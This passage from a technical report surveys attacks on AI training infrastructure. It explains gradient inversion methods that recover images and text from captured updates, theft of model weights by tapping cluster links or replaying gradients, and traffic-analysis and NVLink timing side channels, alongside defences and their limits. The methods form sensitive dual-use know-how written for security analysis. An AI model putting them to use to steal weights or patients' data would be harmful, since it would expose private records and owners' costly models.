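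Intel's TDX also leaks information. In *TDXRay* (2026), a malicious host worked out what users had typed to a language model by watching which parts of memory the software accessed as it split the text into tokens. The host needed only one recording of these accesses and never decrypted the text. Training software tokenizes text in the same way, so a company that does this inside the confidential virtual machine might expose its training data before it computes any gradients. It could instead tokenize the text on its own computers and upload only encrypted tokens.

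*TDXRay* suggests hiding the pattern of memory accesses as a short-term defence, and calls for longer-term changes to the hardware. Similarly, NVIDIA switches off its GPUs' performance counters in the full confidential mode because they could reveal what a program is doing.

### Who still has to be trusted

Customers have to trust the chip makers, who design the hardware and vouch for the keys that sign its reports. Customers who use NVIDIA's default service also trust NVIDIA to verify those reports correctly, although NVIDIA supports isolated sites that can't contact the service. Someone competent also has to read the attested code, because attestation would still succeed if the approved program wrote its weights to an unprotected disk.

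The physical attacks add whoever controls the building to this list. Chuang and colleagues say that, since their disclosure, some operators have begun checking that a machine is in a secure cloud data centre. Others accept only specific processors they know to be in safe places. These checks would make a stolen attestation key much less useful elsewhere, but they again require some of the trust in the cloud provider that the hardware was meant to replace.

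That may be acceptable in a large commercial cloud, where most administrators work remotely and few employees can open a server. It is more acceptable for a federated server if the company that runs it rents the machine from an independent provider, because the company then has no physical access and the provider has little reason to want the hospitals' updates. The hospitals could also mask their updates before sending them, so that someone who broke into the enclave would see only the sum.

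Attested hardware is weakest when the participants own the machines, as in volunteer training. An owner can open the server in private and take as long as the attack requires. If each machine handles all the weights, as in ordinary data-parallel or sharded training, one owner who succeeds can copy the entire model.

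## How much training data can be recovered from a captured gradient

Which protections are worth using depends partly on how much a gradient reveals about the training examples. If it reveals almost nothing, a company on an isolated network mainly needs to protect its weights, and a hospital can let a federated server read its updates. If readable patient records can be recovered from a single update, the hospital has to hide its updates from the server too.

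Gradient inversion means reconstructing training examples from the gradient they produced. A passive attacker only reads the gradient, as an eavesdropper or an honest-but-curious server would. An active attacker also alters the model before the client trains it, which usually requires control of the server.

Nearly all attacks that recover training data from a gradient also need the model's current weights. A federated server or an eavesdropper on sharded training can get both the gradient and the weights. Someone who taps a plain data-parallel cluster would have to get the weights elsewhere, perhaps from a checkpoint, or from the internet if the company is fine-tuning a public model.

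### Searching for data that produces the same gradient

The best-known method treats inversion as a search. Zhu and colleagues started with random noise in place of the image and a random guess at its label (the correct answer, such as "cat"). They computed the gradient that this made-up pair would produce, measured how far it was from the captured one, adjusted the pair to reduce the distance, and repeated. In symbols, they looked for

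x\*, y\* = arg min ‖∇W(x′, y′) − ∇W‖²

where ∇W is the captured gradient and ∇W(x′, y′) is the gradient of the made-up image x′ and label y′. To get the squared distance, the attacker subtracts one gradient from the other entry by entry, squares the differences and adds them up. The procedure resembles ordinary training, except that the weights stay fixed and the data changes.

"Deep Leakage from Gradients" (2019) recovered small photographs almost pixel for pixel, and sentences from a conference web page nearly word for word. The conditions favored the attack, though. Each gradient came from one training step on at most eight examples, and the model's weights were random. The image tests also used a network whose ReLU functions had been replaced with smoother ones, because the attack needs second derivatives.

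Later researchers found ways to work out the label first. In a classifier, the error signal for each possible answer is the probability the model gave it, minus 1 if the answer is correct. If the model gives "cat" 0.2, "dog" 0.5 and "horse" 0.3 for a picture of a cat, the signals are −0.8, 0.5 and 0.3. Only the correct answer has a negative signal, so the signs in the last layer's gradient reveal the label of a single example. With a larger batch, the attacker can usually only estimate how many examples have each label.

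Even with labels, the search often ended in noise when batches were larger or models deeper. *Boosting Gradient Leakage Attacks* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) disputes some researchers' conclusion that many different images must produce nearly the same gradient, which would prevent an attacker from telling which image was real. One small network for recognizing handwritten digits has about 4.9 million parameters, while a batch of 64 such images has 50,176 pixels, so the attacker has about 97 equations for every unknown.

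They also measured how close the failed searches had come. An older attack stopped at a gradient distance of 0.15 to 0.2, but adding noise to the true image changed its gradient by less than 0.1, so the search had stopped well short of a solution. This suggests that the old attacks failed because they searched badly, although counting equations doesn't prove that only one solution exists, since many of the equations may be redundant.

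Fan and colleagues' own attack, FedLeak, is passive. It matches only the largest entries of the gradient, which tend to respond most to changes in the image. To avoid overshooting, it also checks the slope a short distance ahead before each adjustment. They report high-fidelity reconstructions under conditions they consider realistic, with batches of up to 64, updates covering up to 12 local steps, pretrained models and medical images. Three volunteers did part of the scoring by judging whether the original and the reconstruction showed the same thing. A reconstruction could pass that test and still lack the detail needed to identify a patient.

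Generative attacks restrict the search to realistic images. The attacker trains an image generator on data similar to the client's, then adjusts the generator's inputs until the generated image produces the captured gradient. The image looks plausible even when the gradient contains little information, so the attacker may not know which details come from the client's data and which come from the generator. Fan and colleagues add that data similar to the client's is hard to collect in fields such as healthcare.

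### Recovering a batch one example at a time

An attacker may not need to search if the model's first layer is fully connected, meaning that each of its neurons takes in the whole input. For a single example, dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives the input exactly, as the one-layer example showed. In a batch, the images' contributions mix, but an image adds nothing to a neuron's gradient if ReLU sets that neuron's output to zero for that image. When only one image in the batch activates a neuron, the same division recovers that image.

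Earlier attacks recovered only images that were alone in activating some neuron. *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, September 2026) showed that an attacker can use those images to recover others. Suppose neuron 1 responds only to image A, neuron 2 to A and B, and neuron 3 to B and C. The attacker recovers A from neuron 1, runs it through the model to calculate what it added to neuron 2's gradient, and subtracts that amount. Only B's contribution is left, so the attacker recovers B, subtracts its contribution from neuron 3's gradient, and recovers C. The idea comes from erasure codes, which let a receiver rebuild a file from packets that each combine several pieces of it.

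To calculate A's contribution, the attacker needs A's label, and finds it by trying each possible label until one reproduces the observed bias gradient. If two images activated the neuron, the division gives a blend of them, and no label reproduces the gradient. The attacker can therefore tell which recovered images are genuine without seeing the originals.

A passive attacker who captured the gradient of one training step recovered these shares of a batch:

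| Data | Batch of 64 | Batch of 128 | Batch of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (photographs) | 99.7% | 94.7% | 17.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 100% | 100% | 24.7% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 99.4% | 66.6% | 21.5% |
| HARUS (phone motion sensors) | 100% | 47.5% | 11.5% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 48.4% | 1.7% | 0.2% |

An earlier passive attack, SPEAR++, managed at most about 65 examples with a first layer of the same size.

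An untouched network with random weights leaks this much because real images resemble each other. A neuron whose weights happen to match the average image responds to nearly all of them, and a neuron with roughly opposite weights responds only to the images least like the average. If every neuron instead responded to each image independently with a probability of one half, the chance that a given neuron would respond to exactly one of 100 images would be about 1 in 10²⁸.

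In one batch of 256 images, five rounds recovered 17, 18, 13, 10 and 3 images, a total of 61, before the process stalled. The early images, which start the cascade, were mostly atypical and often darker. In a medical dataset, the first records to leak could be the unusual cases, whose patients may also be the easiest to identify.

A malicious server can prolong the cascade by changing the first layer's biases, which control how many images each neuron responds to. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi calibrated these biases with one batch of similar data and recovered more than 90% of the images in batches of several hundred on many datasets.

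The researchers attacked a two-layer network with random weights, which few people would use to classify photographs. It ran in 64-bit arithmetic, far more precise than most large-scale training. With less precision, rounding errors could build up as the attacker subtracts one image after another. Image models usually begin with convolutional layers, which scan small patches of the picture. The researchers leave those layers for future work, along with updates that cover several steps. The attack is more relevant to tables of numbers such as laboratory results, for which a fully connected first layer is a natural choice.

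### Testing which words fit

Text consists of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so an attacker can check candidates one by one. A text of T tokens enters each layer as T vectors, each a list of d numbers, where d is the model's width. Each layer has a table of "query" weights, and every column of that table's gradient is a weighted sum of those T vectors. If T is smaller than d, the columns span only a subspace of the d-dimensional space. The vector for every true token normally lies in that subspace, so the attacker can discard any candidate whose vector lies outside it. With two tokens in a three-dimensional model, for example, the subspace is a plane, and the attacker can discard every token whose vector lies off it.

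DAGER, a passive attack from 2024, tests single tokens against the first layer's gradient and then uses the second layer's gradient to check which sequences fit. In models that generate text, each position depends only on the tokens before it, so the attacker can extend a sentence one token at a time. An eavesdropper on a ring all-reduce who captures the right slices of those two layers' gradients may not need the rest.

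DAGER's yes-or-no test fails if the gradient is slightly inexact. *TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) instead measures how far a made-up token lies from the subspace and adjusts the token to reduce that distance, combining evidence from the first 15 layers. The attack is also passive and uses the gradient of a single step. On Gemma-3-4B, a Google model with about 4 billion parameters, it recovered about 99% of the tokens in one 16-token text and 92% in a batch of eight, compared with 94% and 86% for DAGER.

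The difference was much larger with gradients stored in BF16, a 16-bit format common in training. TIGER's score on a batch of four fell from 99% to 94.5%, while DAGER's fell to zero. TIGER did less well on a model that reads the whole text at once, where the attacker can't work from left to right. It recovered 60% of the tokens from 16 short texts, many in the wrong order.

*SOMP*, by Li and Li (2026), is designed for longer texts in bigger batches. The attacker shortlists tokens that fit the subspace and uses a language model to help assemble them into candidate sentences. The attacker computes each candidate's gradient, subtracts the best match from the captured gradient and repeats, much as in the cascade for images. On a 6-billion-parameter model with a batch of 16 film reviews of up to 512 tokens each, SOMP scored 76 out of 100 and DAGER scored 32.

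The main text and the appendix name different overlap measures for some of the smaller-batch scores, so the exact scale is unclear, but the gap is wide on either measure. With the smaller model, GPT-2, an attack on 16 reviews took 11 to 22 minutes on a consumer graphics card.

Li and Li also tested updates that cover many steps. The passive attacker still recovered about 95% of the words after clients had trained GPT-2 for 10 passes over their local data, and about the same share after 20 passes.

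Attacks of this kind should reach their limit once a batch contains as many tokens as the model is wide, because the gradient can then span the whole space and every token in the vocabulary is consistent with it. For a model 8,192 numbers wide, four passages of 2,048 tokens are enough. In the data-parallel run that Avesani and colleagues described, each GPU processed 65,536 tokens before it shared a gradient.

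Li and Li report recovering meaningful text from batches of 128 reviews, even though that batch size should exceed the ceiling for the models they used. The last stage of their attack compares whole sentences with the gradient, which may partly explain the result, although the shortlist still comes from the subspace. Even so, these attacks look far more dangerous for fine-tuning on short private texts than for pretraining, where a gradient usually covers a huge number of tokens.

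### Adapter updates

In *Reconstructing Training Data from Adapter-based Federated Large Language Models*, Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that sending only the updates to bottleneck adapters, a common type, still leaks a great deal of training data, even though these updates contain few numbers. Bottleneck adapters squeeze the data passing between layers through a narrower layer and then expand it again. They attacked a design with one adapter directly after the layer that turns tokens into numbers. Their attacker is passive and can work from a single update.

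The attacker divides the adapter's weight gradients by its bias gradients and checks which tokens in the vocabulary fit the resulting subspace. This gives the words but not their order. The attacker then arranges them into candidate sentences, discards those that are ungrammatical or make no sense, and tests the rest against the gradient of an adapter deeper in the model. On Qwen2.5-7B, the reconstruction was close to perfect even with 128 texts in the batch. On the smaller GPT2-Large, reconstruction quality dropped to zero at a batch size of 64 on two of the three datasets.

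The adapter's width probably explains the drop. The attacker can recover at most as many distinct tokens as the adapter's narrow layer has neurons, so a layer with 16 neurons would limit the attacker to 16 distinct tokens. In their main tests, Chen and colleagues made this layer half as wide as the model, which is large for an adapter. A narrow adapter offers some protection against this attack, although its designers chose the width to save memory and bandwidth. The attack also doesn't apply directly to LoRA, another common adapter design.

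### The case that these attacks are limited in practice

Sceptics have long objected that gradient inversion works only with tiny batches, untrained models, or information that clients never share. Wang and Li (2025), in *Hear No Evil*, accept that large batches and several local steps make passive attacks difficult, and say this is why researchers turned to malicious servers. They argue that a malicious server can't steal data effectively without being noticed.

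Some servers add an extra layer at the front of the model to capture the input. The standard functions for loading weights in PyTorch and TensorFlow either report an error or ignore a layer that the client's copy of the model doesn't have, so the attack may fail without the client doing anything. This assumes the client defines the model itself. A company that also writes the client's software could presumably add the layer there.

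Servers that change only the weights leave other traces. A server can set the filters in convolutional layers to copy their input, so that an image passes through unaltered, and a client can look for filters in which one entry is much larger than the others. Other kinds of tampering make one example's gradient much larger than the others in the batch, which the client can measure.

SEER, from 2024, is the hardest attack to spot. The server trains the altered weights together with a secret decoder, so neither the weights nor the gradients look unusual. SEER can recover one image, such as the darkest, from a batch of 512. Wang and Li trace its success to batch normalization, which rescales each example using averages over the whole batch and so allows comparisons between images. Many newer models instead normalize each example separately.

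Without that comparison, the server has to choose a brightness range in advance, and it isolates an image only if exactly one falls in that range. If there are M images and M equally likely ranges, the chance is (1 − 1/M)^(M−1), or about 37% for large M. With batch normalization, SEER isolated exactly one image more than 90% of the time. Even at 37%, if rounds were independent, the server would have a 99% chance of isolating at least one image from a client that took part in ten rounds.

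Wang and Li's broadest argument is that local training erases the tampering. A client that trains for several passes over its data pulls the weights back towards the real task before it sends an update. They note that SEER becomes significantly less effective after only five rounds of ordinary one-step training, and infer that several local passes would weaken it much more. This is plausible, but they reason from the conflicting goals of server and client and don't measure the effect of several local passes.

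They also propose a detector for clients that want more certainty. The client trains the received model for five steps on 128 of its own examples and checks whether the mean, spread or largest value in the most vulnerable layers changes abnormally. The check takes less than a second. During normal training of the image model ResNet-18, the detector's scores stayed below 4,000, while one known attack scored nearly 100 billion. A server that knew about the detector would presumably try to cause a much smaller change.

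### Where the two sides assume different things

The FedLeak, TIGER and SOMP attacks leave the client's model unaltered, so there are no malicious changes for a detector to find or for local training to erase. Wang and Li make a good case that clients can catch crude tampering, but most of their argument doesn't apply to attacks like these.

| | Wang and Li | Fan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Server that alters the model | Server that only reads updates |
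| Local steps | Several passes, which should undo the tampering | Up to 12 steps |
| Batch size | Up to 512 for SEER, which extracts one image | Up to 64 |
| Labels | Not central to the argument | Inferred from the last layer's gradient |

They disagree about local steps. Wang and Li say that taking several steps mixes the gradients so much that individual examples become hard to separate. How much they mix depends on how far the weights move. If each step changes the weights only slightly, every gradient is nearly the same as it would have been at the starting weights. The update is then close to the sum of those gradients multiplied by the learning rate, which controls the size of each step. An attacker who knows the learning rate can divide the update by it and treat the result as the gradient of one larger batch.

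Fan and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0001, which makes this approximation fairly good. SOMP's results fit the same explanation. When Li and Li cut the learning rate from 0.0001 to 0.00001, the share of words recovered after 10 local passes rose to almost 100%. Hospitals that fine-tune a pretrained model in small steps therefore probably get less protection from local training than Wang and Li suggest. Training from scratch with larger steps may be safer, but that needs separate testing.

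Fan and colleagues reviewed published federated systems and software and found that batch sizes typically range from 16 to 64, which is small enough for several of the passive attacks. They also found that the two most common settings were a single local step and one full local pass, so neither assumption alone covers ordinary practice.

Early attacks on images sometimes assumed that the attacker knew the labels, which made the search much easier. In a model that predicts the next token, each token's label is simply the token that follows, so an attacker who knows the labels already has the text. Kalikman and colleagues left an older attack, LAMP, out of part of their comparison for this reason. TIGER doesn't need labels, but it assumes that the attacker knows how many texts are in the batch and how long each one is, which a real eavesdropper might have to guess.

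The sceptics' objection about untrained models applies to the erasure-code attack, because the researchers' passive tests of it used only models with random weights. The objection is much weaker against the attacks on text, since Gemma, GPT-J and Qwen were all pretrained.

### What larger batches, clipping, noise and compression change

Larger batches protect training data better against some attacks than others. Going from 128 to 256 images cut the erasure-code attack's recovery on ImageNet by more than 80%, whereas SOMP's score on film reviews was 73.5 with eight reviews and 76.4 with 16. Li and Li gave SOMP a wider search for the larger batch, which probably offset the effect of mixing more reviews in one gradient. Secure aggregation enlarges the effective batch by adding up many clients' updates, unless one of the attacks described earlier succeeds. A hospital with a few hundred records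 may not have enough data for a batch large enough to hide them.

Clipping, which scales gradients down before noise is added for differential privacy, hides very little by itself. If a client clips the gradient of a whole batch, the weight and bias gradients shrink by the same factor, so dividing one by the other gives the same result as before. Clipping each example separately changes how much each one contributes, but their tokens still span the same subspace.

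Kalikman and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.001 to each entry of the gradient, without clipping. At 0.001, TIGER still recovered 71% of the tokens from a single text, but only 19% from a batch of eight. Accuracy after fine-tuning barely fell until the noise exceeded 0.01, ten times the strongest level at which they ran the attack. A client might therefore be able to stop TIGER with little loss of accuracy by adding more noise, though this would need testing. SOMP was more sensitive to noise. On one text and the smaller GPT-2, its score fell from 78 with noise of 0.00001 to 10 with noise of 0.0005.

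The noise Kalikman and colleagues tested was far too weak to give a meaningful differential privacy guarantee, although they describe their result as a success against differential privacy. Suppose the client had clipped the gradient of a single text to a length of 1 and added noise of 0.001. With δ at one in 100,000, ε would be about 500,000 for that one update, whereas a strong guarantee has an ε closer to 1. TIGER therefore shows that a small amount of noise isn't enough, but it provides little evidence about differential privacy at the strength its advocates recommend.

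Chen and colleagues did use clipping, with a limit of 1. Their attack on adapters was about 100% successful with noise of 0.01, roughly 15% or less with noise of 1.5, and below 2% with noise of 2. If the limit covers a client's whole contribution, the same calculation gives an ε above 5,000 for noise of 0.01 and just under 3 for noise of 1.5. The attack thus failed at about the noise level where the formal guarantee becomes meaningful, but Chen and colleagues found that noise this strong made the model unusable.

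Chen and colleagues' result at a noise level of 0.01 is somewhat surprising, because their attack relies on a subspace test similar to DAGER's, and DAGER failed with a thousandth as much noise in Kalikman and colleagues' tests. The gradients may have differed in size, or Chen and colleagues may have used a more tolerant test. They also had the server add the noise after combining the updates, which wouldn't protect clients from that server.

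The loss of accuracy from noise also depends on the task. When Zhu and colleagues trained a small image classifier, enough noise to stop their attack cut the classifier's accuracy from 76% to about 45%. Properly calibrated noise still has an advantage over the other defences here, because its guarantee also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet.

Compression gives much less assurance. In 2019, Zhu and colleagues found that dropping more than 20% of the gradient's entries stopped their attack. Chen and colleagues' attack still had a success rate of 60% to 65% with 90% of entries dropped, and about 25% with 99% dropped. The rate fell below 5% only at 99.9%, where the loss of information badly damaged training. The Covenant-72B scheme drops 98.4% of the values. The comparison is rough because its updates cover many steps and the whole model, but compression of that kind shouldn't count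 as a way to keep private text secret.

Rounding gradients helps even less, at least at the precision most training uses. Zhu and colleagues found that 16-bit gradients didn't stop their attack. Rounding to 8-bit integers did, but it cut the model's accuracy to 54%.

### An experiment that could settle the dispute

Both sides could agree in advance on a realistic test. Several hospitals would fine-tune a pretrained model on records from consenting patients or on synthetic records. People who doubt the attacks would choose the learning rate, batch size, number of local passes and numerical precision, based on systems already in use. The attackers would receive only the weights and updates that a server or eavesdropper would see, without labels, text lengths or similar patient records.

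The score should be the number of records from which the attackers recover specific facts, such as a name together with a diagnosis. Measures of general resemblance overstate leakage, because a language model can write a convincing medical note without any gradient. As a control, the attackers would also run the same method on updates from an unrelated hospital, without knowing which updates were which. Facts about the patients that they guessed equally well from the unrelated hospital's updates wouldn't count as leakage.

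The organizers would then change one setting at a time, starting with the number of local passes and the learning rate. They would also add noise, with proper clipping, at the highest level that reduces accuracy by no more than one percentage point. In a separate trial, the server could alter the model while clients ran Wang and Li's detector, and the attack's designers would know exactly how the detector works.

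If the attackers did no better with the right updates than with the wrong ones after one ordinary local pass, hospitals could reasonably treat gradient inversion as a minor risk under those settings. But a recovery rate far below the 95% in the published tests would be enough to prove the sceptics wrong, because recovering 1% of the records at a hospital with 10,000 patients would expose 100 people.

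## What an eavesdropper learns about the model itself

Gradient inversion matters little to a company that trains on public web text. Such a company mainly stands to lose its weights, which can be very expensive to produce. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights needs only the model's architecture and computing power to run it. The thief might be able to infer the architecture from the structure of the weights, and RAND estimated that the computing power costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

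### Capturing weights from unencrypted traffic

In federated learning, each client selected for a round downloads the whole current model, so an eavesdropper who captures a single unencrypted download has the model. For the 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier examples, that download is 140 GB. If the clients are only training adapters for a public model, the eavesdropper needs to capture only about half a megabyte per adapted matrix.

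In sharded training, each all-gather passes the slices of the weights around a ring of N machines. Each machine already has its own slice, so the link into it carries the other N − 1, or (N − 1)/N of the weights. With 64 machines and the same model, that is about 138 GB. At 400 gigabits (50 GB) per second, the link can carry this in less than three seconds. Capturing the weights takes longer in practice, because the software gathers a few layers at a time and computes in between. But the machines gather the weights twice in every step, so an eavesdropper has many chances to capture them.

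The missing slice is about 2.2 GB and usually contains a small piece of every layer, so the captured model probably wouldn't work well without it. The receiving machine sends that slice to its neighbour in its first transfer, so a tap on the next link would capture it.

The eavesdropper still has to work out which bytes belong to which layer. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) explain in *CloakLM* that this is easier than it sounds, because machine-learning software stores weights in large continuous blocks and reads them in a predictable order. They cite an earlier attack, Hermes, that rebuilt a neural network without loss from traffic captured between a server's main processor and its GPU. They study models in use, and consider weights less exposed during training because the weights keep changing and stay on tightly managed clusters. But the constant change offers little protection near the end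 of a run, because each step then hardly alters the model.

### What one tap misses on a large cluster

Large clusters split their traffic, which reduces how much a single tap can capture. If a server divides each all-gather evenly among eight network cards, the cable to one card carries about 17 GB instead of 138 GB. An eavesdropper who waits for the next training step may not get the rest, because the software will probably send the same part of the model over the same card.

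Tensor parallelism has a similar effect. When eight GPUs split every layer, each gathers only its own eighth of the weights. If the operator also divides the layers into four pipeline stages, each GPU handles one thirty-second of the model, and a tap on its network card captures about 4.3 GB.

These splits offer much less protection against someone who controls a switch that many of the cables run through. An eavesdropper could also move a tap from cable to cable over several days. The pieces would come from different training steps, but late in training they might still combine into a usable model.

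Compressing the weights reduces the data sent but doesn't necessarily protect the model. At 4 bits per weight, the link in the 64-machine ring would carry about 34 GB. The eavesdropper would get a less precise copy, but people often run models at 4 bits anyway, and the theft would take a quarter of the time it takes at 16 bits.

### RAND's advice and later guidance

RAND's 2024 recommendations relied partly on the size of the weights. RAND advised companies to keep all copies on a few closely monitored systems and, in the longer term, to physically limit the bandwidth between those systems and the outside world. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* similarly says that weights are hard to smuggle out unnoticed because they run to terabytes. A thief would need 13 days to send 140 GB through a connection limited to 1 megabit per second.

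An operator can't put that kind of limit on the links between training machines, because sharded training has to move the whole model across them in seconds. The limit has to go at the edge of the cluster, where it can't stop someone from tapping an inside cable and carrying the recording out of the building. RAND also recommended completely isolated networks for training, which would make it harder for an intruder to reach those links.

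More recent guidance covers the traffic itself more closely, though much of it is still in draft. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* concludes that the most widely used security standards weren't designed for AI training. In July 2026, NIST published Guo and Tomlinson's *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft analysis of the problem. A passage quoted in the legal briefing *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* calls for end-to-end encryption and "sometimes physical air-gapping", which means disconnecting a network from all others.

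RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes that facilities running finished models use data diodes, which let data through in only one direction. Diodes would be hard to use between training sites, which need to send updates both ways.

Engineers are also drafting a standard for Security Level 5, the highest of RAND's five levels, which is meant to stop the most capable states. The draft calls for encryption between the processors that train a model. But in *Open Questions*, the drafters say they don't know whether long-distance links can be adequately secured against such attackers, even with several encryption devices in a row. If the links can't be secured, companies would have to move large files between sites on physical media, which might rule out training one model across several data centres.

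### Replaying training from gradients

In plain data-parallel training, the weights never cross the GPU network. An eavesdropper may still be able to calculate them, because each machine works out its new weights from the old weights and the summed gradient, using a fixed rule called the optimizer. The simplest optimizer, gradient descent, is

w(t+1) = w(t) − η g(t)

where w(t) is the weights at step t, g(t) is the gradient averaged over all the machines, and η is the learning rate. Suppose a weight starts at 2, the learning rate is 0.1 and the first two gradients are 3 and −1. The weight moves to 1.7 and then to 1.8. An eavesdropper who knows the starting value and reads both gradients can do the same arithmetic.

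The second half of a ring all-reduce carries the summed gradients, so an eavesdropper on one link sees all but one slice of them. The missing slice crosses the next link, as the missing slice of the weights does.

Large models usually need a more complicated optimizer. Adam, the best known, keeps two running averages for each weight, one of its gradients and one of their squares:

m(t) = β₁ m(t−1) + (1 − β₁) g(t)

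v(t) = β₂ v(t−1) + (1 − β₂) g(t)²

The Adam optimizer moves each weight by roughly η m(t)/√v(t), where η is the learning rate and m(t) and v(t) are running averages of the gradient and its square. Both averages start at zero, so an eavesdropper who records the gradients from the first step can compute them too. The eavesdropper also needs the decay rates β₁ and β₂, the learning rate schedule and a few similar settings. Developers often use standard values, and an eavesdropper who has recorded everything can try several combinations to see which one produces a working model.

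A run of 100,000 steps with a 140 GB gradient produces 14 petabytes of data. The eavesdropper doesn't have to store it all, because a computer fast enough to keep up could apply each gradient to a copy of the model as it arrives and then discard it. Missing a few gradients wouldn't ruin the copy. With gradient descent, a missed gradient leaves the copy wrong by the size of that one step, and the error doesn't grow, because the later gradients still come from the real model.

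The starting weights are public if the company is fine-tuning a public model. When a company trains from scratch, its software normally draws them from a random number generator. The generator always produces the same numbers from the same seed, so anyone who has the code and the seed can recreate the weights. People often choose seeds such as 0 or 42, so an eavesdropper may be able to guess the seed. A checkpoint captured partway through training would also work as a starting point, especially if it includes Adam's running averages.

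If the initial weights stay secret, the eavesdropper learns only how much each weight has changed. A weight that has changed by −0.2 could now be 1.8 or −5. With plain gradient descent, this uncertainty remains however long training runs.

Many training runs use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step and gradually erases the starting weights. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay setting of 0.1, each step multiplies what is left of the starting weights by 0.99997. After 100,000 steps, about 5% is left, so an eavesdropper who assumed that every weight started at zero would be off by only that 5%. Developers usually lower the learning rate during a run, which preserves more of the starting weights, and someone would have to test whether the resulting copy works. Still, a company shouldn't count on secret starting weights to protect a long run.

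### FLIP, FLOP and the tapped client

*On Model Protection in Federated Learning against Eavesdropping Attacks* (Maity and Chakrabarti, 2025) studies an eavesdropper who taps one client's uploads and tries to copy that client's model. It compares two kinds of algorithm. In FLOP, the client uploads its complete new weights, as in FedAvg, the original federated method. In FLIP, the client uploads only the difference between its new weights and the ones it received, as in SCAFFOLD.

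In the paper's mathematical model, the server selects the tapped client for each round with probability p, and the eavesdropper captures each upload with probability γ. The measure of protection is the expected squared distance between the client's weights and the eavesdropper's estimate, which is zero when the eavesdropper has an exact copy. If the client's weights are (1, 2) and the estimate is (1.5, 1), the squared distance is 0.5² + 1² = 1.25.

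FLOP gives no protection in the long run, however small γ is, because the eavesdropper eventually captures an upload, and each one contains the whole model. FLIP gives some protection even if the eavesdropper captures every upload, because the eavesdropper doesn't know the client's starting weights or see what the other clients contributed between this client's uploads.

Maity and Chakrabarti trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10 with eight clients and let an eavesdropper capture half of one client's uploads. Under FLIP, the client's model was 55% to 63% accurate. The eavesdropper's copy was about 10% accurate when it started from zero, which is no better than guessing among ten classes. When it started from weights close to the client's, it reached 20% to 30%. In one setting, capturing every upload raised the copy's accuracy only to about 13%.

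These results depend on the eavesdropper seeing only what the client uploads. Someone who taps an unencrypted connection can usually read the download too, and adding FLIP's uploaded difference to the downloaded weights gives the client's new model exactly. The simulated eavesdropper also did not try to estimate the other clients' contributions. Someone who tapped all eight clients and knew the starting weights could add up their differences and follow the global model from round to round.

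Maity and Chakrabarti also argue that FLIP protects a model better than adding noise for differential privacy does. They tested each stolen model on training images that the eavesdropper had reconstructed from the same traffic. The copies stolen under FLIP scored below 1%, while those stolen from the noisy system scored 13% to 38%. This result is hard to interpret because the reconstructed images were poor in both cases. The images recovered under FLIP were somewhat clearer, so FLIP may have protected the model better and the client's data worse.

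### What encrypted traffic still shows

Encryption hides the contents of a message but leaves its size, timing and direction visible. If a federated client uploads an encrypted update of 280 MB, the model probably has about 70 million parameters at four bytes each, or 140 million at two.

*FLARE* (Shuvo, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) tested whether encrypted Wi-Fi traffic alone reveals the type of model being trained. The researchers recorded traffic from three computers training together and had a classifier distinguish convolutional networks, mostly used for images, from recurrent networks, mostly used for sequences such as sensor readings. The convolutional networks sent large, infrequent bursts, and the recurrent ones sent smaller bursts more regularly. Four to seven minutes of traffic worked best. The classifier's F1 score, which combines the share of detections that are correct with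 the share of true cases found, was at least 98%, and 88% to 91% when the test included unfamiliar kinds of model. The classifier was worse at telling one convolutional network from another.

The Wi-Fi attack needed the size and timing of individual packets, which a 5G network hides from outsiders. But 5G base stations broadcast an unencrypted schedule that lists which device may send or receive next and how much. In *FLINT*, Shuvo, Ashik and Hossain (2026) used that schedule to distinguish convolutional, recurrent and transformer models, with an F1 score of 93% on a small test network. A device in federated training downloads data, goes nearly silent while it trains, and then uploads. This pattern is distinctive, so an observer could also tell which devices were taking part, even though the network changes their identifiers from time to time.

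Data-centre training traffic is even more regular. *TopoOpt* (2022) examined hundreds of production jobs at Meta and found that each job's traffic pattern stayed the same in every step, so the time between repeats is the length of a step. *CASSINI* (2023) plots visibly different traffic patterns for data, pipeline, tensor and hybrid parallelism.

An observer could also estimate the model's size. Suppose eight machines in a ring each send 245 GB of encrypted data per step. In an all-reduce among eight machines, each sends 1.75 times the size of the gradient, so the gradient is 140 GB and the model has 70 billion parameters at two bytes each, or 35 billion at four. For more complicated layouts, *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training* (2025) shows that anyone who knows the architecture and parallel layout can calculate the traffic between each pair of GPUs without running the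 model. An outsider could presumably do this for many plausible designs and look for the one that matches the observed traffic.

These data-centre studies were designed to make training faster, and they measured jobs whose details were already known. Their results show that the traffic contains the information, but not how accurately an outsider could extract it from a busy network running many jobs.

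Knowing an unreleased model's size and how long it has been training would help a competitor or an intelligence agency, though much less than having the weights. In a later report, RAND points out that ideas about how to build a model are harder to contain than weights, because they can leak through very narrow channels, such as a conversation.

### Timing leaks over NVLink and RDMA

A spy program can sometimes detect another program's traffic without reading it. Programs sharing a link slow each other down, so the spy can repeatedly send small messages and time them. Zhang, Marquez and colleagues (2025) found in *NVBleed* that even a 4-byte transfer by another program over NVLink could delay the spy's messages by more than 10%. The two programs don't have to run on the same GPU, as *Beyond the Bridge* (2024) also showed.

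Zhang and colleagues used these delays to identify which of 18 programs a victim was running: ten that trained neural networks and eight molecular simulations. On Google's cloud, their classifier had an F1 score of 97% with two GPUs and 73% with eight. On an older server of their own, it scored about 82% with either two or eight GPUs. Adding data from the GPU's performance counters, which record how many bytes cross each link, raised the eight-GPU scores to 85% and 91%, respectively.

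NVIDIA has released a driver that can block ordinary users from reading those counters, but Zhang and colleagues found that cloud customers could install an older version. In one test on Google's cloud, the researchers used the counters to identify which 3D character another customer's virtual machine was rendering. Encrypting the link wouldn't hide the delays or the byte counts.

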